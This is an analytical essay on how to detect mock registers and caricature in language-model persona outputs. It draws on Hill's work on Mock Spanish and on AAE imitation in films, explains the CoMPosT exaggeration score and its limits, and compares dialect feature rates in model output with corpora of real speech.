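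The performer also maximizes intertextual gaps, the distances between an imitation and its source. Widening the gap on purpose produces a parody. Much of Peter's slang is decades out of date, while the woman he is talking to in the club uses a newer word, "swerve", for dancing. Even white viewers can tell he has got it wrong.

Indexical regimentation narrows what a way of speaking can suggest. In real life, AAE can suggest where a speaker grew up, how well she knows the listener and what mood she is in, among other things. In these films it mostly suggests that the speaker is cool, tough and sexually confident. Bucholtz and Lopez add that the resulting stock characters become the easiest for later performers to copy.

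### Objections and the evidence from hearers

Many people who say "no problemo" mean no harm, and they may reasonably feel that an insult requires intent. Kroskrity (2021) argues in *Covert Linguistic Racisms and the (Re-)Production of White Supremacy* that this defense rests on a common belief that meaning comes mainly from what the speaker thinks and intends. If that were so, speakers would have the last word on whether they had insulted anyone, and the effect on the people they mocked wouldn't count. Collins agrees that Mock Spanish doesn't need conscious racist intentions, only listeners who leave its assumptions unchallenged.

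Intentions still affect how much offense people take. *The importance of being earnest*, a paper on Mock Spanish in mass media, notes that participants in earlier studies thought a speaker's intentions or relationship with the listener might make Mock Spanish less offensive. These excuses apply less to mass media, and less to a language model. Hill's account doesn't require intent, so it applies to persona outputs more easily than an account based on what speakers mean.

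Someone could also object that the same words mean different things to different audiences. Hill herself gives the example of a radio station's billboard that read "Más música, less talk" in a neighborhood with many Spanish speakers. The slogan mixes languages, but the station wanted to attract second- and third-generation Mexican Americans, and Hill doesn't count it as Mock Spanish.

Listeners can hear an accent that isn't there. Hill cites an experiment by Rubin (1992) in which 62 American students heard the same lecture, recorded by a native English speaker from Ohio. While they listened, half saw a picture of a white woman and half saw a picture of an Asian woman. Those who saw the Asian woman often reported an Asian accent, and they scored lower on a test of the lecture's content. Similarly, readers who see a reply labeled "a Hispanic woman" could find an accent in ordinary sentences.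 It would therefore make sense to have people rate some outputs without the label.

Barrett objects to the word "mock". He thinks Mock Spanish is better understood as appropriation, because white speakers treat Spanish words as slang, much as they treat words from AAE. The boy's lesson in *Terminator 2* also includes "chill out", which came from AAE. Hill had already answered this objection with an example from a comic strip, in which a boy asks a girl, "What's happening?", and she answers, "With you? Nada." Few white readers would notice that "What's happening?" has a Black origin, but almost everyone hears "nada" as Spanish.

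Both could be right about different words. When a chatbot says "chill" in its default voice, most readers will probably hear slang. If a prompt asks it to speak as a young Black man and its replies are full of "chill" and "what's happening", the prompt has restored the association with Black speakers that the words had lost.

Barrett also reports how Spanish-speaking workers at a white-owned Mexican restaurant in Texas heard Mock Spanish. The managers gave them orders in English with bits of Mock Spanish, and even managers who knew more Spanish didn't make full use of it. The workers usually concluded that the managers couldn't speak Spanish or couldn't be bothered to, and they didn't hear humor or warmth. When an order went wrong, the managers blamed the workers and drew on stereotypes of them as lazy or uncooperative.

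Hill's own evidence for her theory is mixed. The sociologist Clara Rodriguez was merely puzzled by the Spanish in *Terminator 2*. Educated Spanish speakers often complained about the grammar and the rude words. A Chicano high school counselor in Tucson said that most teachers at the school never used Spanish "unless it's something negative". Latino audiences at Hill's lectures strongly agreed with her, but people who attend a lecture on Mock Spanish aren't representative of Spanish speakers.

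A Chicano businesswoman told Hill that at first you think "that's nice, they're trying", but after hearing more and more of this imitation you realize "there's something nasty underneath". If her reaction is typical, a single persona output may be a poor guide to how a group will react to the model after a month of use.

The last objection is that members of a group also use mock forms of their own group's speech. The Korean American comedian Margaret Cho imitates her mother in an exaggerated accent. This is a kind of Mock Asian, which from other speakers can be a string of nonsense syllables shouted at a stranger. Cho's defenders can say that her audience accepts her as Asian American and knows that she objects to the way America treats Asians. Her listeners can therefore take the accent as a joke about the stereotype, although the joke still depends on the stereotype.

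Chung does not accept this defense. In *From I'm the One That I Want to Kim's Convenience*, she argues that native English speakers who put on exaggerated accents too often help perpetuate employment discrimination. Her examples are Cho and the father in the Canadian sitcom *Kim's Convenience*. *Korean American Perceptions of Margaret Cho's Stand-Up Comedy*, a small interview study of students, found that most of them liked Cho for saying what they couldn't, while others thought she mocked their culture.

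Hill doubts that mock forms do much to undermine racism. She cites research by Roger Hewitt on Black and white teenagers in south London who traded racial insults as a game between friends. By sixteen, such friendships had largely disappeared.

A model can't use Cho's defense, because it depends on who she is and on what her audience knows about her politics. Only a Korean American user who performed the model's routine could use that defense.

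### Signs to look for in a model's output

The film research suggests four signs of a mock register that someone could check for in a batch of persona outputs. None is conclusive, because each can have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | In the films | In persona outputs | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few emblematic features, over and over | Constant "yo"; outdated slang | The same two or three forms in most replies, whatever the question | Writers often suggest a dialect with a few touches |
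| Features in the wrong grammatical places | "Be" as a plain substitute for "is" | "Be" for something that is happening only now | The model, like a learner, makes honest mistakes |
| Quiet features missing | Almost no "ain't" for "didn't" | Thick dialect in conspicuous places and Standard English everywhere else | Real speakers mix varieties too |
| Joking or demeaning topics | Slang about sex and violence | Jokes, crime or sex that the prompt didn't ask for | The user wanted a comedy or a crime story |

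An emblematic feature is one that outsiders readily associate with a variety. Given a persona prompt for a Black woman's opinion of a new phone, a model might write, "Yo, this phone be the bomb! It be in my pocket right now!" This reply relies on only two features, its slang is old, and the second "be" is wrong because the phone is in her pocket at this moment. A different reply might be, "I ain't buy the new one. Can't nobody in my house tell the difference." It uses "ain't" for "didn't" and puts a negative verb at the start of a sentence, two features that the film actors neglect.

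An outsider might well find the first reply more convincing, since it uses the features of AAE that outsiders know. Any test that rewards a model for sounding recognizably Black to people who don't speak AAE could therefore push the model toward the mock version.

Missing quiet features are a warning sign only when the conspicuous ones are present. A persona output in plain Standard English lacks every quiet feature of AAE, but it isn't mockery. A researcher also needs a reference corpus of real speakers' language to judge what is missing, because nobody uses every feature in every sentence. Some quiet features are features of pronunciation, which ordinary spelling doesn't show.

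Comparing a persona's dialect across topics can reveal something that counting features won't. In *Bulworth*, a satire about a senator who takes up rap, a young Black woman named Nina speaks AAE for most of the film. When the senator asks her why there are no more Black leaders, she explains the effects of factory closures in formal Standard English. Harper, cited by Bucholtz and Lopez, sees in this the belief that only Standard English suits intellectual talk. To look for a similar pattern in a model's output, a researcher could ask the same persona for a joke and for an explanation of inflation. Real speakers also become more formal with serious subjects, so a change of style alone proves little. It would be more worrying if the dialect disappeared from every serious answer, especially if the prompt had described a casual chat with a friend.

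The text alone isn't always enough to identify mockery. One of Hill's greeting cards has a single word on the front, "Adiós", which is correct and polite Spanish. The mockery comes from the picture of a small man in a sombrero and striped serape, and from the sarcastic message inside about leaving your friends. Similarly, one reply from a persona can look blameless until somebody sees the prompt, the character's picture or the fifty replies before it. You also can't tell from the words which image a particular reader has in mind, or whether the reader will take them as a joke.

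Even people who hear a parody in person can miss it. In the film *Bringing Down the House*, Charlene puts on a prim white voice to tell Peter that his home is bland and sterile, and he misses the parody and congratulates her on her English.

### When the model isn't joking

A model that answers a survey as a Black woman usually gives no sign that it is parodying anyone, and its developers presumably want it to be accurate. Some of the three film processes therefore apply to this case better than others.

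Deauthentication mostly disappears when a language model does the imitating, because no other character reacts with doubt and the model doesn't drop the voice partway through. Users generally know that they are dealing with a machine, but they may not know that the voice is inaccurate. A filmgoer who laughs at Peter knows that Black people don't talk like that, whereas someone reading a model's survey answer may think that they do.

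An imitation can be inaccurate even when nobody distorts it deliberately. Hill describes a sign in restrooms all over the Southwest that tells Spanish speakers to wash their hands. It reads "Lava sus manos", which has three grammatical errors in three words, but the people who put it up wanted to be understood and weren't joking. A model's misplaced "be" is often a mistake of this kind. It may show that the developers took little care with the variety, which is similar to what the restaurant workers in Barrett's study concluded about their managers. But it becomes a mock register only if the reader also has to draw on a demeaning image to recognize who is supposed to be speaking.

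Indexical regimentation applies most fully to language models, because it requires neither a joke nor an intention. A model can learn from films, parodies and stock characters to associate a Black man's voice with toughness, then reproduce that association in a serious answer written as a Black man discussing his mortgage. If people post such answers online, later models may be trained on them, much as later films reuse stock characters from earlier ones.

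Trying to be accurate has never done much to keep imitation from demeaning people. According to Bucholtz and Lopez, most white minstrel performers of the nineteenth century admired the Black music and comedy they drew on and were proud of portrayals they believed were faithful. Scholars went on describing minstrelsy as authentic until the 1970s.

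## Caricature as individuation plus exaggeration

Caricature looks easier to measure than mockery because exaggeration comes in degrees. The best-known method is CoMPosT, which Cheng and colleagues named after the context, model, persona and topic that describe a simulation. They took their idea of caricature from a study of drawings.

### What makes a drawing a caricature

*A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition* (Perkins, 1975) defines a caricature as a symbol that "exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". A norm is the value people treat as normal, such as the average length of a nose. It is individuating if some people fall above it and others below, so that it helps to tell them apart. A drawing exaggerates when the subject's true measurement lies between the norm and the measurement in the drawing. If the average nose is 5 centimeters long and a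 senator's is 6, a cartoonist who draws it at 9 centimeters is exaggerating. Drawing it at 4 centimeters would distort his face without exaggerating it.

The norm depends on who the subject is compared with. An artist caricaturing Gulliver would make him enormous among the Lilliputians and tiny among the giants. If every character in a comic strip has a huge nose, the artist has exaggerated without caricaturing anyone, because the noses don't distinguish one character from another.

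Unlike some dictionaries, Perkins does not require a caricature to be funny or to pick out defects. Nazi caricatures of Jews were too vicious to be funny, and some artists have drawn kindly caricatures of public figures who sat for them. He also counts performances as caricatures, such as a mimic's exaggerated version of somebody's voice. By this definition, a flattering persona output can be a caricature too.

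Viewers can take a caricature in two ways at once. The senator's 9-centimeter nose is false as a measurement but true as a trend, since his nose is longer than most. Perkins adds that viewers who recognize the true part tend to trust the rest of the picture, including things they can't check. A Nazi cartoonist could therefore draw meanness into a face and have viewers accept it as an observation. Similarly, a reader who notices that a persona output gets one detail of a group's speech right may also believe the opinions in that output, which the model made up.

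A portrayal can also be easy to recognize without being accurate. *Coding spatial variations in faces and Simple shapes* (Rhodes, 1998) cites studies in which people recognized caricatures of faces at least as well as accurate pictures. Perkins examined 38 caricatures of President Nixon and found that most shared four features: a long thin nose, jowls, a deeply curved hairline and a boxy chin. When he altered all four in one of the drawings, the likeness disappeared.

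Perkins limits his definition to individuals, real or fictional, and warns that replacing "individual" with "class" isn't enough to make it cover groups. The senator's nose has one actual size, but a group's features vary among its members. For example, some speakers of AAE use habitual "be" often and others hardly ever. A persona that uses it in every other sentence may match one real speaker and still exaggerate how the group as a whole talks.

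### Caricature and four other faults

Cheng and colleagues apply the definition to groups anyway. They consider a simulation a caricature to the extent that it exaggerates the traits that distinguish the persona and so answers the question less meaningfully. A persona's output can differ from the default voice without being a caricature, since people's opinions on some topics do vary with their backgrounds.

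Four other faults often turn up alongside caricature. Each example in this table shows one fault with as little as possible of the others.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Caricature | Real, distinguishing traits take over the portrayal | A model plays one particular retired bus driver, who sometimes mentions his old route, and brings up the route in every reply |
| Stereotype | The output relies on a generalization about a group | Asked for a woman's forum comment on any subject, the model praises a new vacuum cleaner |
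| Flattening | The variety within a group disappears | Five hundred simulated voters from one town all choose the town's most popular answer |
| Plain inaccuracy | A detail is wrong but exaggerates nothing | An 80-year-old persona remembers starting school in the 1990s |
| Mock register | The reader needs a demeaning image of the group to get the joke | A chatbot in its default voice signs off with "Hasta la vista, baby" |

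The bus driver's route isn't a stereotype, because the trait belongs to one man. The vacuum cleaner example comes from a GPT-4 output. The comment isn't false, since plenty of women buy vacuum cleaners, but the model picked that subject for a woman. Mock register is the hardest fault to isolate. The chatbot isn't portraying a Spanish speaker, so there is nobody to caricature, but according to Hill, the joke still works only if the reader has a stereotype in mind.

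Real outputs tend to mix these faults. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally used the grammatical features of AAE less than real speakers do. This underuse is inaccurate, but Perkins wouldn't call it exaggeration. In one experiment, the models also reproduced stereotypes about Black people's upbringings, in an extremely positive tone.

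Flattening and caricature are especially easy to confuse, although *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) diagnoses them separately in simulated survey populations. Flattening reduces the differences within a group. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education level and region chose the same pair of answers 3.7 to 7.6% of the time, while two personas matched in the same way and played by the model GPT-6-sol did so 46 to 47% of the time.

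Caricature makes a group stand out too much from everyone else. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones and found that group membership predicted the simulated answers more strongly. It measured the link between group and answer with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. With one style of prompt, this was typically about 0.15 higher in Claude Sonnet's simulation of the General Social Survey than in the real data. Giving every simulated conservative the same very conservative answer can both reduce the variety among conservatives and increase their distance from liberals.

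### How CoMPosT works

Take the persona "nonbinary person" and the topic "how to read guitar music". The researchers collect three batches of 100 outputs from the same model:

- **Persona outputs** come from the full prompt, which asks for a comment that a nonbinary person posted on this topic to an online forum.
- **Topic-only outputs** come from the same prompt with just "person" as the persona.
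- **Persona-only outputs** come from a prompt that names the nonbinary person but no topic.

Cheng and colleagues call the topic-only batch the "default-persona simulation" and the persona-only batch the "default-topic simulation".

The sentence-embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 then turns each output into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

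The individuation score is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the persona outputs from the topic-only outputs. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It learns from 80% of the vectors and then classifies the rest, here 40 outputs. Guessing would score about 0.5. If the classifier does no better than that, the researchers stop, because a portrayal that can't be told from the default can't be a caricature.

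If the classifier succeeds, the researchers measure exaggeration. They start by finding the words that distinguish the persona-only outputs from the topic-only ones, using a method from political science called Fightin' Words. A word's odds are the number of times it occurs divided by the total count of all other words. The method divides the word's odds in one set of outputs by its odds in the other and takes the logarithm, so 0 means the word is equally typical of both.

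On its own, this log-odds ratio makes rare words look important. A word that occurs once in one batch and never in the other would have an infinite ratio. The method therefore adds counts from related texts to both batches. It then divides the log-odds ratio by its standard error to get a z-score, which is high only when the difference is large compared with chance variation. Cheng and colleagues keep words with a z-score above 1.96 and call them seed words.

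Suppose each batch contains 10,000 words, and "identity" occurs 80 times in the persona-only batch and 10 times in the topic-only batch. The related texts add 1,000 words to each batch, including two uses of "identity", so its adjusted odds are 82 to 10,918 and 12 to 10,988. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.93, and the standard error is roughly the square root of 1/82 + 1/12, or 0.31. The z-score is therefore 6.2, and the word stays. With the same adjustment, a word that occurs once in the persona-only batch and never in the other gets a z-score of only 0.4 and drops out.

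Each seed word then gets a vector of its own, the average of the embeddings of the sentences that contain it. The researchers average the vectors of the persona words and subtract the average of the topic words:

axis = mean of persona-word vectors − mean of topic-word vectors

The axis is a direction that runs from talk about the topic toward talk typical of the persona. Cosine similarity measures how closely an output's vector follows it, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for the opposite direction. Write *s* for the average similarity of the persona outputs, *t* for the topic-only outputs and *p* for the persona-only outputs. The score is then:

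exaggeration = (*s* − *t*) / (*p* − *t*)

A score of 0 means that the persona outputs match the topic-only ones along this axis, and a score of 1 means that they match the persona-only ones, as if the model had ignored the topic. With invented values of 0.10 for *t*, 0.50 for *p* and 0.34 for *s*, the score is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.6. The comments about guitar music are then 60% of the way from the topic-only outputs to what the model writes for a nonbinary person when it has no topic.

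Cheng and colleagues describe the score as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula can produce values outside that range. If *s* were 0.54 in the same example, the score would be 1.1. The score also becomes unstable when *t* and *p* are close. With *t* at 0.10 and *p* at 0.12, an *s* of 0.13 gives a score of 1.5. The two values could be this close when the topic is already near what the persona talks about unprompted, as with a conservative persona and the size of government.

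### What GPT-4 did in 2023

Cheng and colleagues ran the method on GPT-4, then the state of the art. Their 15 personas covered five races or ethnicities, three genders, three ages and three political leanings, plus the plain "person". The forum experiment used 30 pairs of topics, each with a general and a specific version. Half came from WikiHow, which publishes practical guides, and half from ProCon.org, which covers public controversies. The interview experiment used the "I am [persona]" survey format with 30 contentious questions from the Pew Research Center, without the multiple-choice options. They generated 100 outputs for every combination of persona, topic and context.

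The classifier distinguished every persona from the default better than chance. In the forum, it was least accurate on "man" and "woman". In the interviews, it scored above 0.95 on every persona, so individuation couldn't show which personas the model caricatured more. The researchers attribute these high scores to the interview answers being less varied, which makes them easier to separate.

The exaggeration scores were more informative. In the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest averages. In the interviews, the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona in the top five. The man and woman personas had the lowest scores.

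When the topic was reading guitar music, one nonbinary persona wrote that learning it "transcends the limits of gender" and praised the guitar community for being accepting, while a male persona found the guide's step-by-step explanations easy to follow. When the topic was cars, a nonbinary persona wanted a gender-neutral design, while a male persona was happy with his new Ford Mustang.

General topics produced more caricature than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics more than controversial ones. "Health" produced the most. The researchers tested it at five levels of detail, ending with questions from Reddit, such as what was the best thing someone had done for their mental health during a very dark period. Caricature scores fell as the questions became more specific. This may be because a one-word topic gives the model little to write about, so it relies on the persona.

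They recommend specific topics for this reason, and they suggest trying personas with more facets. More recent evidence makes the second suggestion look doubtful. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that personas differed less from each other as their descriptions became more complex, both in the model's internal representations and in their behavior. If individuation falls after a researcher adds detail, the caricature may have softened or the personas may have blurred together.

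### Newer models and retellings of history

*Shachi* (2025), which presents a framework for simulating groups of AI agents, later repeated the test with 15 personas and 30 pairs of topics on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model even older than GPT-4. The aim was to reproduce a published experiment in the new framework, so the result doesn't show whether caricature has become less common.

In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) applied the method to models from 2024 and 2025 in a different setting. They asked GPT-4o to retell 197 events from January 2000 to February 2025, each through two narrators, one directly affected and one at a distance. For a 2019 gold mine collapse in Afghanistan, the narrators were a survivor and a government official. The researchers defined narrators by their roles in the event rather than by demographic labels such as race or gender, which they worried would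 hide the variety within a group.

A classifier distinguished directly affected narrators from a neutral account with 92.3% accuracy, and other narrators from a neutral account with 94.9% accuracy. The average exaggeration score was 0.458 for directly affected narrators and 0.384 for the others, a moderate difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.084 and 0.106. Both kinds of narrator rarely used offensive language, so a toxicity filter would have missed the difference.

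The two narrators seldom contradicted each other outright. The average contradiction score was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a few events scored far higher, mostly military, political or moral controversies. For example, when the governor of Illinois commuted 167 death sentences in 2003, a victim's relative felt that justice had been erased, while a reform advocate called the decision an act of moral courage. The directly affected narrators used slightly more passive verbs.

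The difference in exaggeration is hard to interpret because the persona-only prompt includes the narrator's role but not the event, and some roles reveal more of the event than others. "Survivor of the Mine Collapse" reveals most of it, while "Afghan Government Official" reveals almost nothing. A survivor's persona-only text will therefore probably resemble the full retelling, which raises the exaggeration score even if the retelling is sensible. Lamia and colleagues warn that the score may not distinguish an expressive style from exaggeration, especially in emotional texts.

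Other recent studies have found related problems without using the CoMPosT score. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described simulated users as fond of risk or averse to it, then asked them to choose between a bright orange phone case and a gray one. Attitude to risk affected choices like this in all 13 models tested. In five open models, it affected them in 38 to 76% of test scenarios even when the prompt stated that the user had no color preference. The study tested personality traits rather than social groups, but the result resembles the example of the nonbinary guitarist, whose identity dominated the response to a question it had little to do with. Caricature of individual personas may also add up when the personas interact. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) found that a few partisan statements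 in the personas were enough to split a simulated social network almost completely.

### Does a high score mean caricature?

Perkins's definition requires the subject's true measurement, which CoMPosT doesn't have. The same model writes the persona outputs and both of the batches that anchor the scale, so no real speaker enters the calculation. Suppose a model's Hispanic personas bring up their heritage in 60% of forum comments, whatever the subject. The model would be exaggerating if real Hispanic people did so in 5% of theirs and accurate if they did so in 60%, but its score would be the same in both cases. A high score shows that a persona answers a question much as it talks when it hasn't been asked one. That is often a symptom of caricature, but it isn't what Perkins meant by exaggeration. The survey comparison in *When Synthetic Users Fail* comes closer because it uses real people's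 answers, though only to multiple-choice questions.

Without a fixed point outside the model, comparing scores between models is risky. In the invented example, *t* was 0.10, *s* was 0.34 and *p* was 0.50. If a new model writes more one-sided persona-only texts, so that *p* rises to 0.70 while *t* and *s* stay the same, the score drops from 0.6 to 0.4. The new model looks less prone to caricature because its persona-only texts are more extreme.

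The "woman" persona shows how the score can miss a stereotype. Cheng and colleagues report that its outputs contained various gender stereotypes but scored low, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't catch every kind of bias. The seed words may explain why. For a woman talking about holidays, the persona words include "vacuum", "cleaner", "skin" and "suction", because when given no topic, the model often had women review products. The score therefore measured how much her comments on holidays resembled a product review, and comments that stereotyped her as the family cook could still score near zero. For a man, the persona words include "laptop", "battery" and "performance", so his low score isn't good evidence that the model portrays men well.

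The words for the race and nonbinary personas are closer to what a reader would expect and resemble the stereotypes that Cheng reported in an earlier study, *Marked Personas*. The researchers checked the axes by looking through these lists and by confirming that each seed word still fell nearer its own side when they left it out. They didn't ask people whether the high-scoring outputs read like caricatures, and they left human evaluation to future work.

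#### Dialect

The score may not detect a caricature of how a group talks at all, because embeddings mainly represent meaning. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that EmbeddingGemma produced highly similar embeddings for pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in a dialect. Cheng and colleagues used a different embedding model, but the two serve a similar purpose.

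If the result carries over, the mock reply about a phone that "be the bomb" would get a vector close to that of a plain sentence about liking a phone, so its exaggeration score on the topic of phones could be near 0. The individuation step might still catch the reply, since a classifier can learn a small but consistent difference, but the individuation score doesn't show what the difference is.

Language models can respond to dialect even when an embedding rates the dialect and standard versions of a text as highly similar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) asked six generative models to label the sentiment of social media posts. Even after the researchers screened out most translation errors, 13 to 48% of posts got a different label in AAE than in Standard English. To test whether CoMPosT responds to dialect, a researcher could run matched pairs of sentences through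 its embedding model and check whether the dialect version moves along the axis.

The 2023 results don't answer the question, because they seem to contain little dialect. For a Black persona discussing the removal of historic statues, the top seed words include "black", "race", "racism", "conversations" and "understanding", but not "ain't" or "yo". The persona's high scores appear to reflect how often it talked about race. For dialect, the log-odds method may be more useful than the axis built on it, because the method counts words directly. It would pick out an overused "yo" but could miss a misplaced "be", since word counts don't capture grammar.

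#### Answers in which identity matters

The statue example leads to a different objection. A Black persona might say that a monument to a slaveholder makes her think the town doesn't mind what was done to her ancestors. Many real people would give this direct answer to the question, but it moves toward the persona side of the axis because it mentions race. The same problem arises with the survivor of the mine collapse, because anyone who lived through the disaster would talk about the friends they lost.

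The design reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An answer about both race and statues contains plenty of topic words, which pull it back toward the topic side. Controversial topics, where identity is more often relevant, also scored lower than uncontroversial ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the method mostly picked up legitimate appeals to identity. But these scores are averages over many topics, so a particular good answer could still score high.

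A better test would include both questions where the persona's defining trait is relevant and questions where it isn't. Ren and colleagues did this for risk by asking each simulated user about the phone case and about a choice where risk should matter, such as choosing between a sales region with steady sales and one with variable sales. For groups, a researcher could ask the same Black persona about the statues and about how to write a business case, which was also one of the 2023 topics. Race belongs in many honest answers about the statues, but if it also dominates the advice on the business case, a high score is much harder to excuse.

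## Comparing a model's dialect with the speech of real speakers

CoMPosT compares a model's output only with other output from the same model. Finding out whether a persona exaggerates how a group talks requires counts from the group's real speech. Linguists get these counts from a reference corpus, and they used this method to study imitations of AAE years before chatbots could produce them.

*Representations of Blackness by White Women* (2010) compares white women in Columbus, Ohio, with white women on television. The Columbus women had lifelong ties to African Americans and used features of AAE. The television figures were Buckwild, from the reality show *Flavor of Love*, and Rita, a character in the sitcom *Whoopi*. The television figures overperformed the dialect compared with the Columbus women, though people tended to assume that the real women talked like them. The choice of reference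 group made this finding possible, because a comparison with Black speakers might have shown only that white women on television don't talk like Black people.

### From a list of features to a rate

The researcher first chooses which features to count. A list of the features a dialect contains is a poor guide to that choice. Earlier systems for turning Standard English into other varieties took their rules from eWAVE, the grammar database. In an example from *DialectLLM*, one of these systems rendered "Do you have any tips" in Irish English as "Thou have any tips". Irish annotators objected that "thou" is archaic, and a corpus of recent speech would have shown how rare it is. To test for a mock register, the researcher also needs to count both features that outsiders notice and features they don't.

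The next step is to write a detector, a program that finds each feature. "Ain't" needs little more than a word search. Habitual "be" is harder, because the program has to distinguish "she be singing" from "let her be". The null copula is harder still, because the program has to recognize that a verb is missing.

A detector's precision is the share of the sentences it flags that really contain the feature, and its recall is the share of sentences with the feature that it flags. Accuracy, the share of all sentences it classifies correctly, can be high even for a bad detector when the feature is rare. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 sentences contain habitual "be", and a detector finds 27 of them but wrongly flags 90 others. Its accuracy is about 99% and its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 23%, and its count is nearly four times the true number.

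The researcher then runs the detector on both sets of texts and works out a rate. The simplest is the number of sentences with the feature per 10,000, but a long sentence offers more chances to use a feature than a short one. Kou and colleagues therefore counted opportunities where they could, meaning places where the writer might have used the dialect form but used the standard one:

density = dialect forms / (dialect forms + standard forms in the same kind of place)

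If a persona drops "is" or "are" 6 times and keeps it 18 times where AAE allows dropping it, its density is 6/24, or 25%.

Finally, the researcher compares each feature's grammatical environment, meaning the words and constructions around it. A model could use "ain't" as often as people do and still sound wrong if it often wrote "it ain't" but never wrote "she ain't".

### Seven features in three models

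Deja Dunlap and Thomas McCoy applied this method to AAE in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*. Their main reference was a set of 272 transcribed interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). They also randomly sampled 110,000 tweets from TwitterAAE, a collection of 1.1 million tweets, mostly from 2013, by users who probably wrote in AAE.

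The study tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B, which are small or older models that newer ones have long overtaken. Each model wrote 1,000 interview-style life stories and was asked for about 187,500 tweets. The tweet prompt specified African American Vernacular English, but the interview prompt described only an African American man or woman from a particular city, so any dialect in the life stories was the model's own addition.

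This table gives the interview results as the number of sentences per 10,000 that contain each feature.

| Feature | Example | People | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | I ain't tired | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Negative concord | She don't never call nobody | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Null copula | They at work | 355 | above 355 | 291 | 633 |
| Habitual "be" | He be late on Mondays | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
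| Multiple modals | We might could go | 26 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Perfective "done" | I done told you | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Double comparative | This one is more taller | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

(The paper's introduction puts Llama's use of habitual "be" at 14% of the human rate, but the figures in its table work out at 46%.)

For each feature, Dunlap and McCoy compared the share of sentences containing it in human and model text. They used a two-proportion test, or Fisher's exact test when the expected counts were very small. Every difference in the interviews was statistically significant, but the size of the differences is more informative. With 50,000 or more sentences on each side, even a tiny difference is significant. The tests also treat every sentence as independent evidence, although the models repeated many phrases from one story to the next.

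#### Do the rates look like a mock register?

White film actors who imitate AAE tend to rely on a few conspicuous features and miss the ones that outsiders don't notice. Gemma and Llama partly fit this pattern. Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as people did, and Llama used it 1.9 times as often. But Gemma used negative concord only 37% as often as people did, and Llama only 45% as often.

The models' longer sentences explain little of the excess. Gemma's sentences averaged 68 characters and Llama's 73, compared with 60 in CORAAL. After a rough adjustment for length, Gemma still used "ain't" 2.6 times as often as the CORAAL speakers, and Llama 1.5 times as often.

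Dividing the rate of one feature by the rate of another avoids the problem of length, because both rates come from the same sentences. This table shows the number of sentences with "ain't" for each sentence with negative concord.

| | People | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 0.17 | 1.35 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Tweets | 0.97 | 2.81 | 3.29 | 0.57 |

In the interviews, people used "ain't" about once for every six cases of negative concord. Gemma used it four times for every three cases, which is eight times the human ratio. Llama's ratio is four times the human one.

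The raw rates in the tweets differ a good deal from those in the interviews. Llama used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people, but it also used slightly more negative concord. Gemma used both less often than people. GPT-4o-mini had used hardly any dialect in its interviews apart from the null copula, but in the tweets it used habitual "be" twice as often as people when the prompt asked for AAE. The ratio of "ain't" to negative concord remained about three times the human ratio for both Gemma and Llama, so their preference for "ain't" is more consistent than the raw rates suggest.

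But it is weak evidence of a mock register. A model that relied on emblems would probably overuse habitual "be", but all three models underused it in the interviews. Negative concord isn't a quiet feature either, since teachers have long warned children about "double negatives". Multiple modals and perfective "done" are better examples. They are almost absent from the models' interviews, but they are also uncommon in people's speech.

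GPT-4o-mini's interviews, by contrast, contain almost no "ain't" and about one twenty-third as much negative concord as the human interviews. The model wasn't prompted to use dialect, so its mostly standard grammar is defensible.

#### The strange case of the null copula

The apparent exception is GPT-4o-mini's null copula, which appeared 1.8 times as often as in people's speech. This is more likely a fault in the detector than real overuse, because it would be odd for the model to overuse this feature of AAE while avoiding "ain't".

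Dunlap and McCoy's comparison of grammatical environments supports this suspicion. They listed the ten subjects that people used most often with each feature. For the null copula in the interviews, the list includes "him" and "me", which are not normally subjects. The program may have wrongly counted a sentence like "That made me stronger" as missing a verb after "me". GPT-4o-mini's excess null copulas are mostly after "it" and "that", as one would expect if the model often wrote sentences like "That made it special". The program recorded no null copula in the model's text after "he", "she" or "they", where people often used one.

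The null copula detector was 96% accurate on a hand-annotated sample of about 500 CORAAL sentences. But Dunlap and McCoy count a null copula in only 3.5% of CORAAL sentences, so a program that never found one would be about as accurate. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't show whether the detector finds null copulas reliably, and they don't report precision or recall.

Kou and colleagues had similar trouble with a different detector. It missed 77% of null copulas in a set of test sentences but flagged one in up to 51% of replies to people who had written in Standard English, so they dropped the feature from their count. GPT-4o-mini's null copula rate is best left out of arguments about caricature until someone checks its sentences by hand.

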